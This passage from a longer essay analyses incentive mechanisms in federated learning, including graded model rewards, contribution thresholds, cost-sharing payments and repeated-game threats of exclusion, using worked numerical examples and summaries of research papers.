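*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) observes that classical theories of fair division assume a reward cannot be copied. A trained model can be, so denying a hospital a copy saves almost nothing, and its patients get worse diagnoses. Other members benefit only if they compete with the excluded hospital.

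Sim and colleagues give an example with two members, A and B, whose data are worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together. If both receive the full model, their rewards total 16. To grade the rewards, they use each member's Shapley value, the average value it adds over all the orders in which members could join. A adds 7 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 5. B adds 5 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 3. If rewards are strictly proportional to Shapley values, A gets the full model, worth 8, and B gets a model worth 3/5 as much, or 4.8.

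The total falls from 16 to 12.8, so 3.2 is wasted. The second member also gets a model worth only 4.8, less than the 5 it would have had alone. A milder rule raises the ratio of 3/5 to a power $\rho$ between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by 8. With $\rho = 0.5$, the second member gets a model worth 6.2, which is better than working alone, and the waste falls to 1.8. With $\rho = 0$, nothing is wasted, but members who contribute more no longer get a better model.

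Grading can also discourage small members from taking part. *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that existing reward methods made the "rich get richer" when members kept training on new data. Its method first estimates each member's contribution and then gradually makes the rewards more equal.

A threat of exclusion avoids most of this waste if it never has to be carried out. If every member contributes enough because it would otherwise be excluded, all of them receive the full model, and the only waste is the extra work of running a more complicated protocol. But this works only if every member can contribute enough. A rural hospital with 400 scans can't supply 4,000, so a consortium that required that many would have to exclude it in every training run. A graded model reward is similarly wasteful whenever members differ, because everyone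 except the top contributors gets a worse model, even if they have contributed all they can.

Karimireddy and colleagues accept that free access to the model gives the greatest welfare once the data exist. They defend withholding because it affects how much data members collect, and they argue that more data will probably be better for society in the long run. On this view, withholding is worthwhile only if the threat of it brings in enough extra data to make up for the welfare lost by restricting access.

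## When conditional access makes contributing worthwhile

A threat of exclusion brings in extra data only if members would rather comply than leave. Suppose a consortium shares its model only with members that contribute at least $r$ data points. A member that refuses falls back on its outside option, which in the simplest case is a model trained on its own data. In the accuracy model of Karimireddy and colleagues, complying is worthwhile if

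$$a(M_{-i} + r) - a(m_i^*) \ \ge\ c_i\,(r - m_i^*).$$

Here $M_{-i}$ is the number of points the other members contribute. The left side is the gain in accuracy over the model the member would train alone on $m_i^*$ points. The right side is the extra cost of the required contribution.

In the ten-member example, a member working alone collects 464 points and has a utility of 0.811. If the consortium requires 215 points from each member, a tenth of the group's optimal total, and the other nine comply, the tenth member gets a model with 0.907 accuracy by contributing fewer points than it would collect for itself. The right side of the condition is therefore negative, and the member's utility rises to 0.885. If it stopped contributing, it would lose access to everyone else's data and its utility would fall by about 0.075, whereas under free access it would lose only 0.002 in accuracy. It also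 has no reason to contribute more than 215 points, because collecting another point would lower its utility ten times as much as the added accuracy would raise it. Everyone contributing exactly 215 points is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

The consortium could demand much more, up to 1,211 points from each member. The model would then reach an accuracy of 0.932, but after subtracting 0.121 for the burden of providing the data, each member's utility would be 0.811, the same as working alone. Any higher requirement would make members prefer to work alone. This limit rises with the size of the group, from 928 points each for two members to about 1,340 for a hundred. It can never exceed 1,392, three times the solo amount, because no amount of data raises accuracy above 0.95.

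A better outside option lowers the limit sharply. If members could download a public model with 0.88 accuracy but could not improve it with their own data, the ten-member consortium could require at most about 372 points from each. If the public model's accuracy were 0.89, no equal requirement would work, because even the best one gives members a utility of only 0.885.

### An all-or-nothing threshold

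Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration in Participant-Centric Federated Learning*, study a threshold of this kind for members that differ in their costs and in how much they value the model. Each member chooses how many records to train on in each round. If all members together use $B$ records and member $k$ uses $B_k$ of them, its utility is

$$U_k = \theta_k \ln(1 + \sqrt{B}) - A_k B_k,$$

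where $\theta_k$ is the value it places on the model and $A_k$ is its cost per record. A member that uses fewer than $B_{th}$ records receives no model and has a utility of zero. Meeting the threshold is therefore worthwhile if the other members together use at least

$$\left(e^{A_k B_{th}/\theta_k} - 1\right)^2 - B_{th}$$

records. This amount is larger for members that value the model less or have higher costs, so they join only when others already contribute a lot.

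This dependence can prevent the members from settling on any set of choices. Huang and colleagues give an example with two members and a threshold of 20 records. The keener member wants a total of 45 records, and the other is willing to join only if the keener one uses at least 35. Alone, the keener member uses 45. The other then joins with 20, so the keener one cuts back to 25, keeping the total at 45. But 25 is too few for the other member, which leaves, and the keener one goes back to 45. No Nash equilibrium exists, because at every step one of them wants to change its choice. Huang and colleagues solve this by removing wavering members one at a time until the rest have an equilibrium. The removed members do not receive the model, even though they would sometimes have been willing to meet the threshold.

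The server then tries every possible threshold and keeps the one with the highest total utility. In simulations where half the members valued the model highly and half did not, this greatly increased the number of contributors:

| Members | Average contributors under free access | Average contributors with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.4 | 17.0 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 45.2 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 91.2 |

Total data grew by as much as ninefold. In a separate comparison, total utility was at least 92% of the highest possible, although the arrangement with the highest total had the fewest contributors. In that arrangement, a few keen members did the work and everyone received the model. A high participation rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a consortium serves its members.

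These results probably overstate how much a consortium can demand, because Huang and colleagues give an excluded member a utility of zero, as if it couldn't train a model on its own data. Under the same assumption, the ten members in the earlier example would tolerate a threshold of about 9,435 points instead of 1,211. Even so, some members that valued the model little left the simulated consortia because the threshold was too high. More would probably have left if they could have trained their own models.

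Huang and colleagues' scheme protects members with little data. The threshold for access can't exceed the smallest member's dataset, so a rural hospital with 400 scans can always meet it. But one very small member can therefore lower the threshold for everyone. The server also needs honest reports of each member's costs, data and valuation, and the theory assumes that everyone's data are alike. When data differ, choosing requirements becomes much harder. Procaccia and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest set of contributions that meets every member's accuracy target is then NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to work in all cases.

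### A graded rule

Karimireddy and colleagues want to collect as much data as possible, and they do it with a graded model reward. If member $i$ contributes $m_i$ points, the accuracy of the model it receives is

$$
\begin{cases}
a(m_i) & \text{if } m_i \le m_i^* \\
a(m_i^*) + (c_i + \varepsilon)(m_i - m_i^*) & \text{if } m_i^* \le m_i \le m_i^{\max} \\
a\left(\sum_j m_j\right) & \text{if } m_i \ge m_i^{\max}
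\end{cases}
$$

A member that contributes up to $m_i^*$ data points, the amount it would collect on its own, receives only the accuracy its own data could have given it. Beyond $m_i^*$, each further point raises that accuracy by slightly more than the cost of collecting it, with $\varepsilon$ as the margin. At $m_i^{\max}$, the member receives the accuracy of the model trained on everyone's data, which is the best the server can offer.

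The table follows one member of the ten when the other nine contribute 1,211 points each and $\varepsilon$ is close to zero.

| Points contributed | Accuracy received | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.809 | 0.020 | 0.789 |
| 464 | 0.857 | 0.046 | 0.811 |
| 800 | 0.891 | 0.080 | 0.811 |
| 1,211 | 0.932 | 0.121 | 0.811 |
| 1,500 | 0.932 | 0.150 | 0.782 |

Between 464 and 1,211 points, the member's utility barely changes, and the member keeps contributing only because of the margin $\varepsilon$. It stops at 1,211 points because it already has the full model, which another point would hardly improve.

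No other rule can collect more, because a member will not accept a utility below what it gets alone, and no model can be more accurate than all the data allow. The cost of a member's contribution therefore can't exceed the accuracy of the full model minus the member's solo utility. The graded rule brings every member to this limit. Each member's contribution also improves the full model, which raises the limit for the others, until all ten reach 1,211 points. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is unique when members could also handle the task alone. Everyone then receives the full model, so the server never has to carry out its threat.

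The rule depends on the server knowing members' costs accurately. If a member's real cost were 10% higher than the server assumed, each point beyond 464 would cost it more than it earned. The member would contribute about 436 points and receive only the model it could have trained alone. The server could guard against this with a larger margin, but it would then collect less data. A member would still meet a threshold of 215 points even if its cost were 13 times what the server assumed. Karimireddy and colleagues also have a version for when the server can't verify costs, but that version collects less data and gives high-cost members a weaker model.

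Members with little data gain nothing from the graded rule. A rural hospital with 400 scans can't reach 464, so it receives a model with an accuracy of 0.85, the same as it could have trained without joining. With the threshold of 215, it would receive the full model. The graded rule better suits Karimireddy and colleagues' main example, companies that test self-driving cars, because they can pay to collect more data.

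### Who gains from the extra data

The rule that collects the most data is the worst of these arrangements for the members:

| Arrangement for ten equal members | Total points collected | Accuracy | Joint utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free access | 464 | 0.857 | 8.53 |
| Threshold of 215 each | 2,150 | 0.907 | 8.85 |
| Graded rule | about 12,110 | 0.932 | 8.11 |

Members collect 26 times as much data under the graded rule as under free access, yet their joint utility is lower, and the same as if they had never collaborated. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the rule always leaves each member with the utility it would get alone. They see an advantage in this, because a member that finds a cheaper way to collect data keeps the whole benefit. For example, a member that halved its cost would raise its utility from 0.811 to 0.839, just as it would outside the consortium.

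The gain from collaboration goes instead to outsiders who use the members' products, such as patients who get better diagnoses or passengers in safer cars. Whether this justifies the members' loss depends on how much these outsiders value accuracy beyond what members already take into account. In the example, the graded rule is better overall than free access if outsiders value each gain in accuracy a little more than half as much as the members do. It is better than the threshold of 215 only if outsiders value accuracy about three times as much as the members do. Even then, a threshold of about 543 points would be better than either. Collecting the maximum is the best policy only if outsiders value accuracy about 12 times as much as the members do.

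A government that sets rules for self-driving cars might reasonably accept that figure, since crashes harm people who aren't the manufacturer's customers. But a consortium of banks that writes its own rules has no reason to choose the graded rule, because its members would be better off with a moderate threshold, or even with free-riding.

### Nobody wants to join first

Meeting the access condition makes contributing worthwhile for each member only if the others contribute too. Suppose the ten members face a threshold of 1,000 points, and the server accepts no data from members that fall short of it. A member that stays out has a utility of 0.811, whatever the others do. What it gets from joining depends on how many others join:

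| Others who join | Utility from joining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.787 |
| 1 | 0.805 |
| 2 | 0.813 |
| 9 | 0.830 |

Joining is worthwhile only if at least two others join. Full participation is therefore an equilibrium, but so is an empty consortium, because each member would rather stay out than join alone. A member that expected either all of the others to join or none of them would join only if it put the chance of all joining above about 55%.

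This problem arises because the threshold is higher than the 464 points a member would collect alone. With a threshold of 215, a member could join first, contribute its usual 464 points and lose nothing if nobody followed. The graded rule also avoids this risk, since a member is never worse off under it than training on its own data.

The risk returns for tasks that are too costly for any member alone. At a cost of 0.05 per point, a single member would not start, but the graded rule could draw about 158 points from the ten members and reach an accuracy of 0.79. If nobody else contributes, however, the server has no extra accuracy to offer, so contributing nothing is also an equilibrium. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this outcome unlikely in practice because it has lower utility. Their argument is weak here because their rule leaves members with almost no utility from such a task even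 when everyone contributes.

They also propose a more practical remedy: the organiser contributes some of its own data at the start. With the threshold of 1,000, an initial contribution of about 1,600 points would be enough to make joining worthwhile for a member that expected no others to join. Once that member joined, the others would have even more reason to do so, and the consortium would end up with 10,000 points from its members. A hospital network or a public funder could supply the initial dataset, but the server would have to share its benefits only with members that met the threshold.

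Members can also sign pledges that bind only if enough others sign, which economists call assurance contracts. Suppose each of the ten members can sign a promise to contribute 1,000 points that takes effect only if at least three sign. If fewer sign, everyone is free to train alone. If three or more sign, every signatory has a utility of at least 0.813, so a member can't lose by signing. A member that expects the pledge to fail might still not bother to sign, but an organiser could make signing the better choice in every case by offering signatories a small payment if the pledge fails.

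Requiring all ten signatures would also protect the members, but a single refusal would stop the project. A low quorum works better here because those who refuse to sign don't receive the model, so they can't get it by waiting for three others to do the work.

### Payments instead of a worse model

A consortium can also share its costs. Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues, in *Incentives in Federated Learning*, propose that members who spend less than average on data compensate those who spend more. Member $i$ receives

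$$p_i = \beta\left(c_i m_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} c_j m_j\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of members and a negative amount is a payment to the others. The payments always add up to zero, so the consortium needs no outside money. The fraction $\beta$ depends on the members' costs, and when these are equal it is $1 - 1/n$.

For the ten equal members, $\beta$ is 0.9, and each member bears a tenth of the total cost, whoever collected the data. A further point costs its collector only 0.00001 after compensation, so members keep collecting until the total reaches 2,154 points, the best amount for the group. Each member has a utility of 0.885, the same as under the threshold of 215. If one member collected all the data, it would spend 0.215 and receive 0.194 from the other nine.

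Payments therefore help hospitals that are short of data. A hospital with 50 scans can't meet a threshold of 215, but it can contribute the 50 and pay for the rest of its share.

Withholding is still necessary, because a member that could refuse to pay and still take the model would be a free-rider. Murhekar and colleagues prove that the outcome is best for the group only among arrangements where every member contributes something, and they argue that the server can cut off members that contribute nothing. The mechanism also requires everyone's costs to be public and assumes that only the total amount of data affects accuracy. In tests, payments raised members' average utility by about 2% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and about 4% on the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with letting members choose their contributions without payments.

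Huang and colleagues doubt that payments between members are practical, because it is hard to measure how much each member benefits from the others. Hospitals would have to agree on how much money a percentage point of accuracy is worth, and trust each other's accounts of what their data cost.

Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *You Get What You Give*, aim for fairness instead. Their mechanism adds up the accuracy that all members receive and gives each member its Shapley value of this total, using payments to cover any difference between that value and the accuracy the member receives. Money therefore goes from members that mainly benefit from others' data to members whose data add a lot.

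This fairness leads members to collect too much data. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, explain that a Shapley value also counts what a member would add to small groups, where data are scarce and each point is worth more. The mechanism therefore rewards the member as though its data were more valuable than they are in the full consortium. In the ten-member example, the mechanism has an equilibrium in which each member contributes about 736 points. Accuracy reaches 0.927, but each member's utility is only 0.853, about the same as under free access with an equal split.

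Alkarmi and colleagues compare this with an older idea from public goods theory, the externality mechanism. Each member proposes how much everyone should contribute and a price for each member's data, but cannot influence the prices it faces. In equilibrium, the consortium reimburses members for the cost of their data and charges them according to how much they benefit from everyone's. The ten equal members would each contribute 215 points, and none would make or receive a net payment.

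| | Shapley mechanism | Externality mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | No, members contribute too much | Yes |
| Each member's benefit equals its Shapley value | Always | Only when equal members contribute equally |
| Nobody worse off than alone, equal members | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody worse off than alone, different data | Not always | Yes, if no member's data harm another's model |

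The better mechanism depends on what drives members away. The externality mechanism can be quite unfair. In one calculation with three different members, one received 80% of its Shapley value and another 139%. But each was still better off than it would have been alone, whereas the Shapley mechanism can charge a member so much for other members' data that the member would rather leave. A consortium that must keep every member has a stronger case for the externality mechanism.

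That case is still mostly theoretical. The guarantees hold only if each member's data benefits at least three members, and Alkarmi and colleagues have no procedure for members to reach the equilibrium during training. Their simulations calculate the best contributions directly. They also trained real models for three members with 400 images of digits each. At a moderate cost per image, some members preferred to leave under the Shapley mechanism, although the theorem rules this out for equal members. The theorem uses a smooth formula for accuracy, but the members' contributions kept fluctuating in the test.

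The money can also come from outside the consortium. In *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) use payments from the model's customers to reward those who train it, and report up to 352% more social welfare than under existing mechanisms. Customers who benefit from the extra data would then help pay for it. This suits a company that sells access to its model better than a group of hospitals that use theirs internally.

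### Finding an equilibrium without payments

Members could also adjust their contributions as they train, without payments or withholding. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) describes an algorithm in which each member sends the server its updated model and the number of records it will use in the next round. The member raises this number if using another record would increase its net payoff, and lowers it otherwise. If each member's payoff responds strongly enough to its own choice, there is only one equilibrium, and contributions approach it quickly. If there are several equilibria, an extra term in the calculation, which shrinks over time, steers members towards the one with the highest welfare.

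This algorithm can't solve the free-rider problem, because it only chooses among equilibria that already exist. With free access, the ten members contribute 464 points in total in every equilibrium. The algorithm could lead them to share this work equally instead of leaving it to one member, but it couldn't raise the total toward 2,154. Maleki and colleagues also assume that members follow the steering term, which serves the group and not their own interests. The algorithm would be more useful combined with a threshold or payments, which change the equilibria.

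### Members who lose before they gain

The comparisons so far have been between a finished shared model and a finished model that a member trains alone. But training takes hundreds of rounds, and a member bears costs from the beginning, when the shared model is still poor. In *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026) kept a running total of each member's gains and losses relative to training alone, using the cost-sharing payments described above. After 200 rounds, between 79% and 100% of members still had a net loss.

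The comparison is harsh on the shared model because it uses a fully trained local model as the benchmark from the first round and leaves out the resources needed to train it. A hospital working alone would also start with an untrained model. The comparison fits best where a hospital already has a working model and has to decide whether to keep investing in a shared one.

One remedy is to let members reduce their contributions whenever their losses exceed a limit, but Meghrazi and colleagues prove that a low limit will very probably stop the training altogether. All members start at a loss, so they all cut back, and the shared model never becomes good enough for them to recover. In the paper's experiments, contributions collapsed in 56 of 57 runs with low limits.

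One proposal is a grace period whose length is announced before members join. Members contribute without protection until it ends, and only losses after that count towards the limit. Each member also trains its own version of the model's last layer to adapt the shared model to its own data. After the grace period, 94–100% of members were at least as well off in each round as they would have been alone, provided their data didn't differ too much. With very different data, the figure was 88% on CIFAR-10, compared with 14% without these measures. On MNIST it was only 43%, because some members had so few kinds of digit that they could already recognise them perfectly alone.

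The guarantee assumes that every member will eventually do better in the consortium than alone, and Meghrazi and colleagues note that the original work on cost-sharing payments doesn't show this. A grace period can keep members in the consortium during early losses if the finished model meets the access condition, but it gives a member with an excellent model of its own no reason to stay.

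## When the threat of exclusion works over repeated training rounds

A member that takes part only once has no future access to lose. If the consortium trains again, a member that contributes too little now may be denied later models. Whether that threat deters free-riding depends partly on the member's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values the next round relative to the present one. A hospital with a discount factor of 0.9 values a gain in the next round at 90% of the same gain today, and a gain two rounds away at 81%. The factor can also reflect doubt about whether the project will continue. If a project has a 10% chance of ending after each round, and its members would otherwise value future gains as much as present ones, their discount factor is 0.9.

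In the four-player token game, suppose that everyone gives until somebody keeps its tokens, and that nobody ever gives again after that. A defector earns 44 tokens once and 20 in every later round, instead of 32 each time. It gains 12 immediately and loses 12 in each round that follows. With a discount factor of $d$, those later losses are worth $12d/(1-d)$ today, so giving is at least as good as defecting if

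$$d \ \ge\ \frac{44-32}{44-20} = 0.5.$$

It is then an equilibrium for everyone to give, which it could not be in a single game. It is still an equilibrium for everyone to keep, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

The threat of exclusion also works only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If they know it is the tenth, nobody can punish them for keeping their tokens in that round, so they all keep them. Nothing they do in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so they keep their tokens in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A consortium with funding for a fixed number of training runs could face this problem.

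### Returning to the single-run equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues apply the same threat to federated learning. Each round of their game is an entire training run, and members return for the next one with new data. Zhang and colleagues look for a plan in which more members contribute than in a single run, backed by the threat that everyone will return to the single-run equilibrium for good if anyone falls short. Economists call this Friedman reversion, after James Friedman. Member $n$ keeps to the plan if its discount factor satisfies

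$$d_n \ \ge\ \frac{U_n^{\text{cheat}} - U_n^{\text{plan}}}{U_n^{\text{cheat}} - U_n^{\text{single}}},$$

where the three utilities are what it gets in a run by cheating on the plan, by following it, and in the single-run equilibrium.

We can apply their formulas to the earlier example of five hospitals with 1,000 records each. Suppose the plan asks the third hospital for all its records and the last two for a few hundred between them.

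| Hospital | Records in a single run | Records under the plan | Lowest discount factor for complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 1,000 | Any |
| Second | 1,000 | 1,000 | Any |
| Third | 400 | 1,000 | 0.58 |
| Fourth | 0 | 300 | 0.72 |
| Fifth | 0 | 100 | 0.65 |

The total rises from 2,400 records to 3,400 if every hospital has a discount factor of at least 0.73. But the threat could not make all five contribute everything. The last two hospitals would then be worse off than when they free-rode on 2,400 records, so a return to the single-run equilibrium would leave them better off.

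In simulations with 200 members, the best plan reduced the number of free-riders from 137 to 1. With 181 members, it increased the amount of data used by 82.3%. These simulations used a discount factor of 0.8. When it was about 0.87 or higher, members used all their data.

These results assume that contributions are verified and known to every member. In an ordinary consortium, a free-rider can fake both its update and its record count. The simulations therefore measure how much the threat of exclusion could achieve if the consortium could already detect free-riders.

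The punishment also falls on the wrong members, because nobody loses access to the model and a hospital that cheats goes back to free-riding on the others. If using a record costs every hospital the same, the first hospital in the example loses almost fifty times as much as the fifth from the return to the single-run equilibrium, because the first cares far more about accuracy.

### Excluding only the defector

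The consortium could instead expel the defector and continue without it. In the token game, an expelled player keeps its 20 tokens each round, so deterring defection still requires a discount factor of 0.5. The three remaining players earn 24 tokens each if they keep giving, compared with 20 if cooperation collapses.

But the smaller group has less to offer its members. If one of the three now defects, it earns 36 tokens once instead of 24, and the threat of falling back to 20 deters it only if its discount factor is at least 0.75. With a discount factor of 0.6, four players can sustain giving but three cannot, so expelling one leads the rest to stop giving too. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, model such chains of exits and find that a small change in the strength of sanctions can cause many members to leave. A consortium of fifty would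 usually survive the loss of one member, unless that member held much of the useful data.

The general condition for targeted exclusion is simple. Let $v$ be the value of access per round, $o$ the value of the outside option, $c$ the cost of contributing, and $L$ the number of rounds a free-rider enjoys before the consortium detects and excludes it. A contributor gets $v - c$ in every round. A free-rider gets $v$ for $L$ rounds and $o$ from then on. Contributing is at least as good if

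$$\frac{v-c}{1-d} \ \ge\ \frac{(1-d^L)\,v + d^L o}{1-d}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d^L (v-o) \ \ge\ c.$$

If access is worth $2c$ more than the outside option, a member that expects detection after one round needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep contributing. The minimum rises to 0.79 if detection takes three rounds and 0.93 if it takes ten, because the free-rider saves for longer before it loses access.

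The threat of exclusion can't sustain contribution if $v - o$ is smaller than $c$, however patient the members are, and for a member with unusual data $v - o$ may even be negative. Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, point out that members can't leave in the model of Zhang and colleagues or in *Understanding Partnership Formation and Repeated Contributions in Federated Learning*, which treats contribution as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their own model, contributing costs nothing, but a shared model suits a member less the further its data lie from the group's average. With 25 members and fairly large differences between them, their formula gives an equilibrium in which seven members with similar data train together and the other 18 have no reason to fear exclusion because they prefer their own models.

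Yi and colleagues also derive an equilibrium for the repeated game in which members punish a deviation forever, but they consider it unrealistic because it requires members to be fully rational and fully informed. They propose instead that members respond to recent results. Participation then settles close to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so members who don't look ahead achieve little of the extra cooperation that repetition could support.

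### When an excluded member keeps its model

An excluded member usually keeps the last shared model it received, which may remain useful for years. The condition above instead assumes that the member falls back on its outside option immediately.

Suppose that the old model's advantage over the outside option shrinks by a factor $r$ each round. In the first round after exclusion, the member still has $r(v-o)$ of the advantage, in the second $r^2(v-o)$, and so on. Adding up the discounted losses changes the condition to

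$$d^L (v-o)\,\frac{1-r}{1-dr} \ \ge\ c.$$

The table shows how much more access must be worth than the outside option when $d$ is 0.9 and detection takes one round.

| Advantage the old model keeps each round | Smallest $v - o$ that deters free-riding |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1.1c$ |
| 50% | $1.2c$ |
| 90% | $2.1c$ |
| 99% | $12.1c$ |
| 100% | No amount is enough |

Late in a training run, $r$ is close to 1 because the model hardly changes anymore. The threat of exclusion is stronger early in a run, or between runs if the data change quickly. A bank's fraud detector probably becomes outdated faster than a hospital's model for reading X-rays, because criminals change their methods to avoid detection, while human anatomy stays much the same. A consortium that hosts its model securely avoids the problem.

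### Would members carry out the threat?

Excluding a useful member also hurts those who remain. In the token game, each of the three other players earns 24 tokens without the defector but would earn 32 if it returned and contributed. All four would therefore be better off if the group overlooked the defection, and the threat of exclusion does little to deter a player that expects the others to overlook it.

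Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, describe a tribesman who skips a collective hunt and argues that expelling him would only mean less meat for everyone. The tribe expels him anyway. In their model, members expel anyone who defects, anyone who fails to vote for expelling a defector, anyone who fails to punish that failure, and so on. A member who spares a productive defector therefore bears the penalty alone but gets only a share of the benefit of keeping him.

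This rule can sustain cooperation even when everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody cooperates in the last round, so the group loses nothing by expelling a member just before it, and the threat of that expulsion makes members cooperate in earlier rounds. The result requires membership to be valuable even when nobody contributes. A consortium that hosts its model can meet this requirement, because members want to keep using the model after the last round. If every member holds its own copy, a member expelled before the last round loses nothing, and cooperation unravels as before.

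The rule deters any single member from being lenient, but all the members could still agree to forgive a defector. A hospital with the consortium's only scans of a rare tumour might well persuade them to forgive it. A protocol that withholds the model automatically would make forgiveness harder, though the members could presumably vote to change it.

Forgiving a free-rider after a limited punishment is less of a threat to cooperation. In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, expulsion lasts one round. If access is worth $3c$ more per round than the outside option, an expelled member loses $2c$, because it also avoids contributing $c$. With a discount factor of 0.9, that future loss is worth $1.8c$ in the round when the member free-rides, which is more than the $c$ it saves by doing so.

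A short exclusion does not deter free-riding when the member keeps a model that ages slowly. If the old model retains 90% of its advantage each round, the member is better off outside for the first three rounds, because it keeps most of the benefit without contributing. The exclusion would have to last at least 12 rounds to be a deterrent. A consortium that wants to readmit members quickly therefore has a strong reason to host its model so that members can't keep a copy, or to readmit them only after they have made up their missed contributions.

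Readmission may also be necessary for members to report one another honestly, as *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows for groups that learn about defections by word of mouth. In the paper's example, Ann, Bob and Carol work in pairs, and only the two partners in a pair see what happens between them. Suppose two partners could sustain an effort of 4 on their own. If news of every defection always reached the third person, the threat of losing both partners could sustain an effort of 8.

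Suppose Ann shirks on Bob, and the group's rule is to expel her permanently. If Bob tells Carol, the two of them are left as a pair and can sustain an effort of only 4. If he conceals it, Carol will work at the group's higher level and he can shirk on her. Ali and Miller prove that Bob reports honestly only if the group was aiming for an effort of no more than 4. Permanent expulsion therefore sustains no more effort than the pairs could sustain separately. If Ann will eventually return, Bob can expect to work with both partners in the future, so he has more to lose by shirking on Carol. The group can then sustain more effort, as long as its members are patient enough or there are enough of them.

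The operator of a trusted server that checks every update has no such motive to hide what the checks find. The problem matters more in consortia without a server, where members exchange models directly and must rely on one another's reports.

### Noisy monitoring

An honest member will sometimes appear to defect because a computer crashes or a batch of scans is mislabelled. If this happens to each member in 2% of rounds, at least one member of a 17-member consortium will appear to defect in 29% of rounds. If every apparent defection ended cooperation for good, the consortium would last between three and four rounds on average. If the consortium expelled only the member that appeared to defect, each honest member would last 50 rounds on average.

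Noise also weakens the threat against free-riders. Let $q$ be the chance that the consortium excludes a free-rider in a given round, and $f$ the chance that it wrongly excludes a contributor. If exclusion is permanent and the old model becomes worthless at once, contributing is worthwhile when

$$v-o \ \ge\ c\,\frac{1-d+dq}{d\,(q-f)}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, this gives the following requirements:

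| Free-riders excluded per round | Contributors wrongly excluded per round | Smallest $v - o$ that deters free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $1.1c$ |
| 50% | 0% | $1.2c$ |
| 50% | 5% | $1.4c$ |
| 20% | 0% | $1.6c$ |
| 20% | 5% | $2.1c$ |
| 20% | 10% | $3.1c$ |

If the consortium never excludes a contributor by mistake, missing most free-riders in any one round does little damage. Mistaken exclusions are more harmful because they reduce the benefit of contributing. When contributors are as likely to be excluded as free-riders ($f = q$), contributing gives a member no protection, so the threat of exclusion has no effect, however valuable the model is.

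Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, prove that cooperation is impossible if the group receives too little information per member about its members' behaviour, relative to their impatience, $1-d$. A consortium that watched only the accuracy of the shared model would get about the same information whether it had ten members or a hundred, so its members would have to become more patient roughly in proportion to its size. Checking each member separately avoids this, because the information then grows with the group.

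Collective punishment works much less well in large groups. A rule that punishes everyone when too few members perform well gives each member little reason to contribute, because one member's behaviour rarely decides whether the group passes. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that to sustain any cooperation this way, $1/(1-d)$ must grow exponentially with the number of members. They contrast this with a cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec, which monitors individual sales and punishes the producers who break its rules, without starting a price war.

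A consortium can check a random sample of its members each round instead of all of them. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this comes close to the best that any monitoring with the same amount of information could achieve. If the consortium thoroughly checked a random fifth of its members each round and never made a mistake, the requirement would be the $1.6c$ in the table. A thorough check might mean sending an auditor to confirm that a hospital has the scans it claims and trained on them, which would be too expensive to do for every member every round.

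### Reputation without exclusion

*Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (Huynh, Tran and colleagues, 2026) simulates a network with no server in which participants imitate successful neighbours. The study's settings specify 2,500 nodes in a 50 × 50 grid, although its description of the procedure mentions a 5 × 5 grid. Each node exchanges models with its four neighbours. Cooperators share the models they have trained, while defectors send back the parameters they received. Half the nodes, chosen at random, start as cooperators.

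A node's payoff rises as its model improves. Training reduces the payoff by 3 units and communication by 0.5. From time to time, each node compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen neighbour and may copy the neighbour's strategy. The chance of copying is 82% if the neighbour's payoff is 5 units higher.

In Huynh and colleagues' study, cooperation fell below 5% without a reputation system. Nodes benefited from sharing early in training, when models were improving quickly, but later the gains no longer outweighed the burden of sharing, and defection spread. The researchers then gave each node a reputation multiplier that started at 1, rose by 0.1 when the node cooperated and fell by 0.1 when it defected, within limits of 0.5 and 1.5. The multiplier increased the gains and reduced the losses of nodes with a good reputation, and did the opposite for nodes with a bad one. Cooperation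 rose to nearly 100%, and average accuracy reached 82%, compared with about 70% without reputation.

This is weak evidence for exclusion, because no node loses access to its neighbours' models. The simulation assumes the value of a good reputation instead of deriving it from how nodes treat one another. The multiplier also can't turn a loss into a gain, so once models stop improving, two cooperators with the best possible reputation still lose about 2.3 units each per exchange. Mutual cooperation then leaves nodes better off than mutual defection only if the separate penalty on pairs of defectors exceeds that loss. Huynh and colleagues do not explain who would impose this penalty in a network without a server. Their nodes also copy successful neighbours without looking ahead, so a threat of exclusion would influence them only after they had seen excluded neighbours do badly.

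## Evidence from laboratory groups and working consortia

Economists have repeatedly observed in the token game that many people will pay to punish a free-rider even when they gain nothing from it. This matters for federated learning because a threat of exclusion deters only those who expect the others to carry it out.

Fehr and Gächter let players assign one another penalty points after each round. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth. The punisher paid 1 token for a single point and up to 30 tokens for ten. A selfish player would never pay to punish in the last round, and by the backward reasoning described earlier, nobody should pay in any earlier round either.

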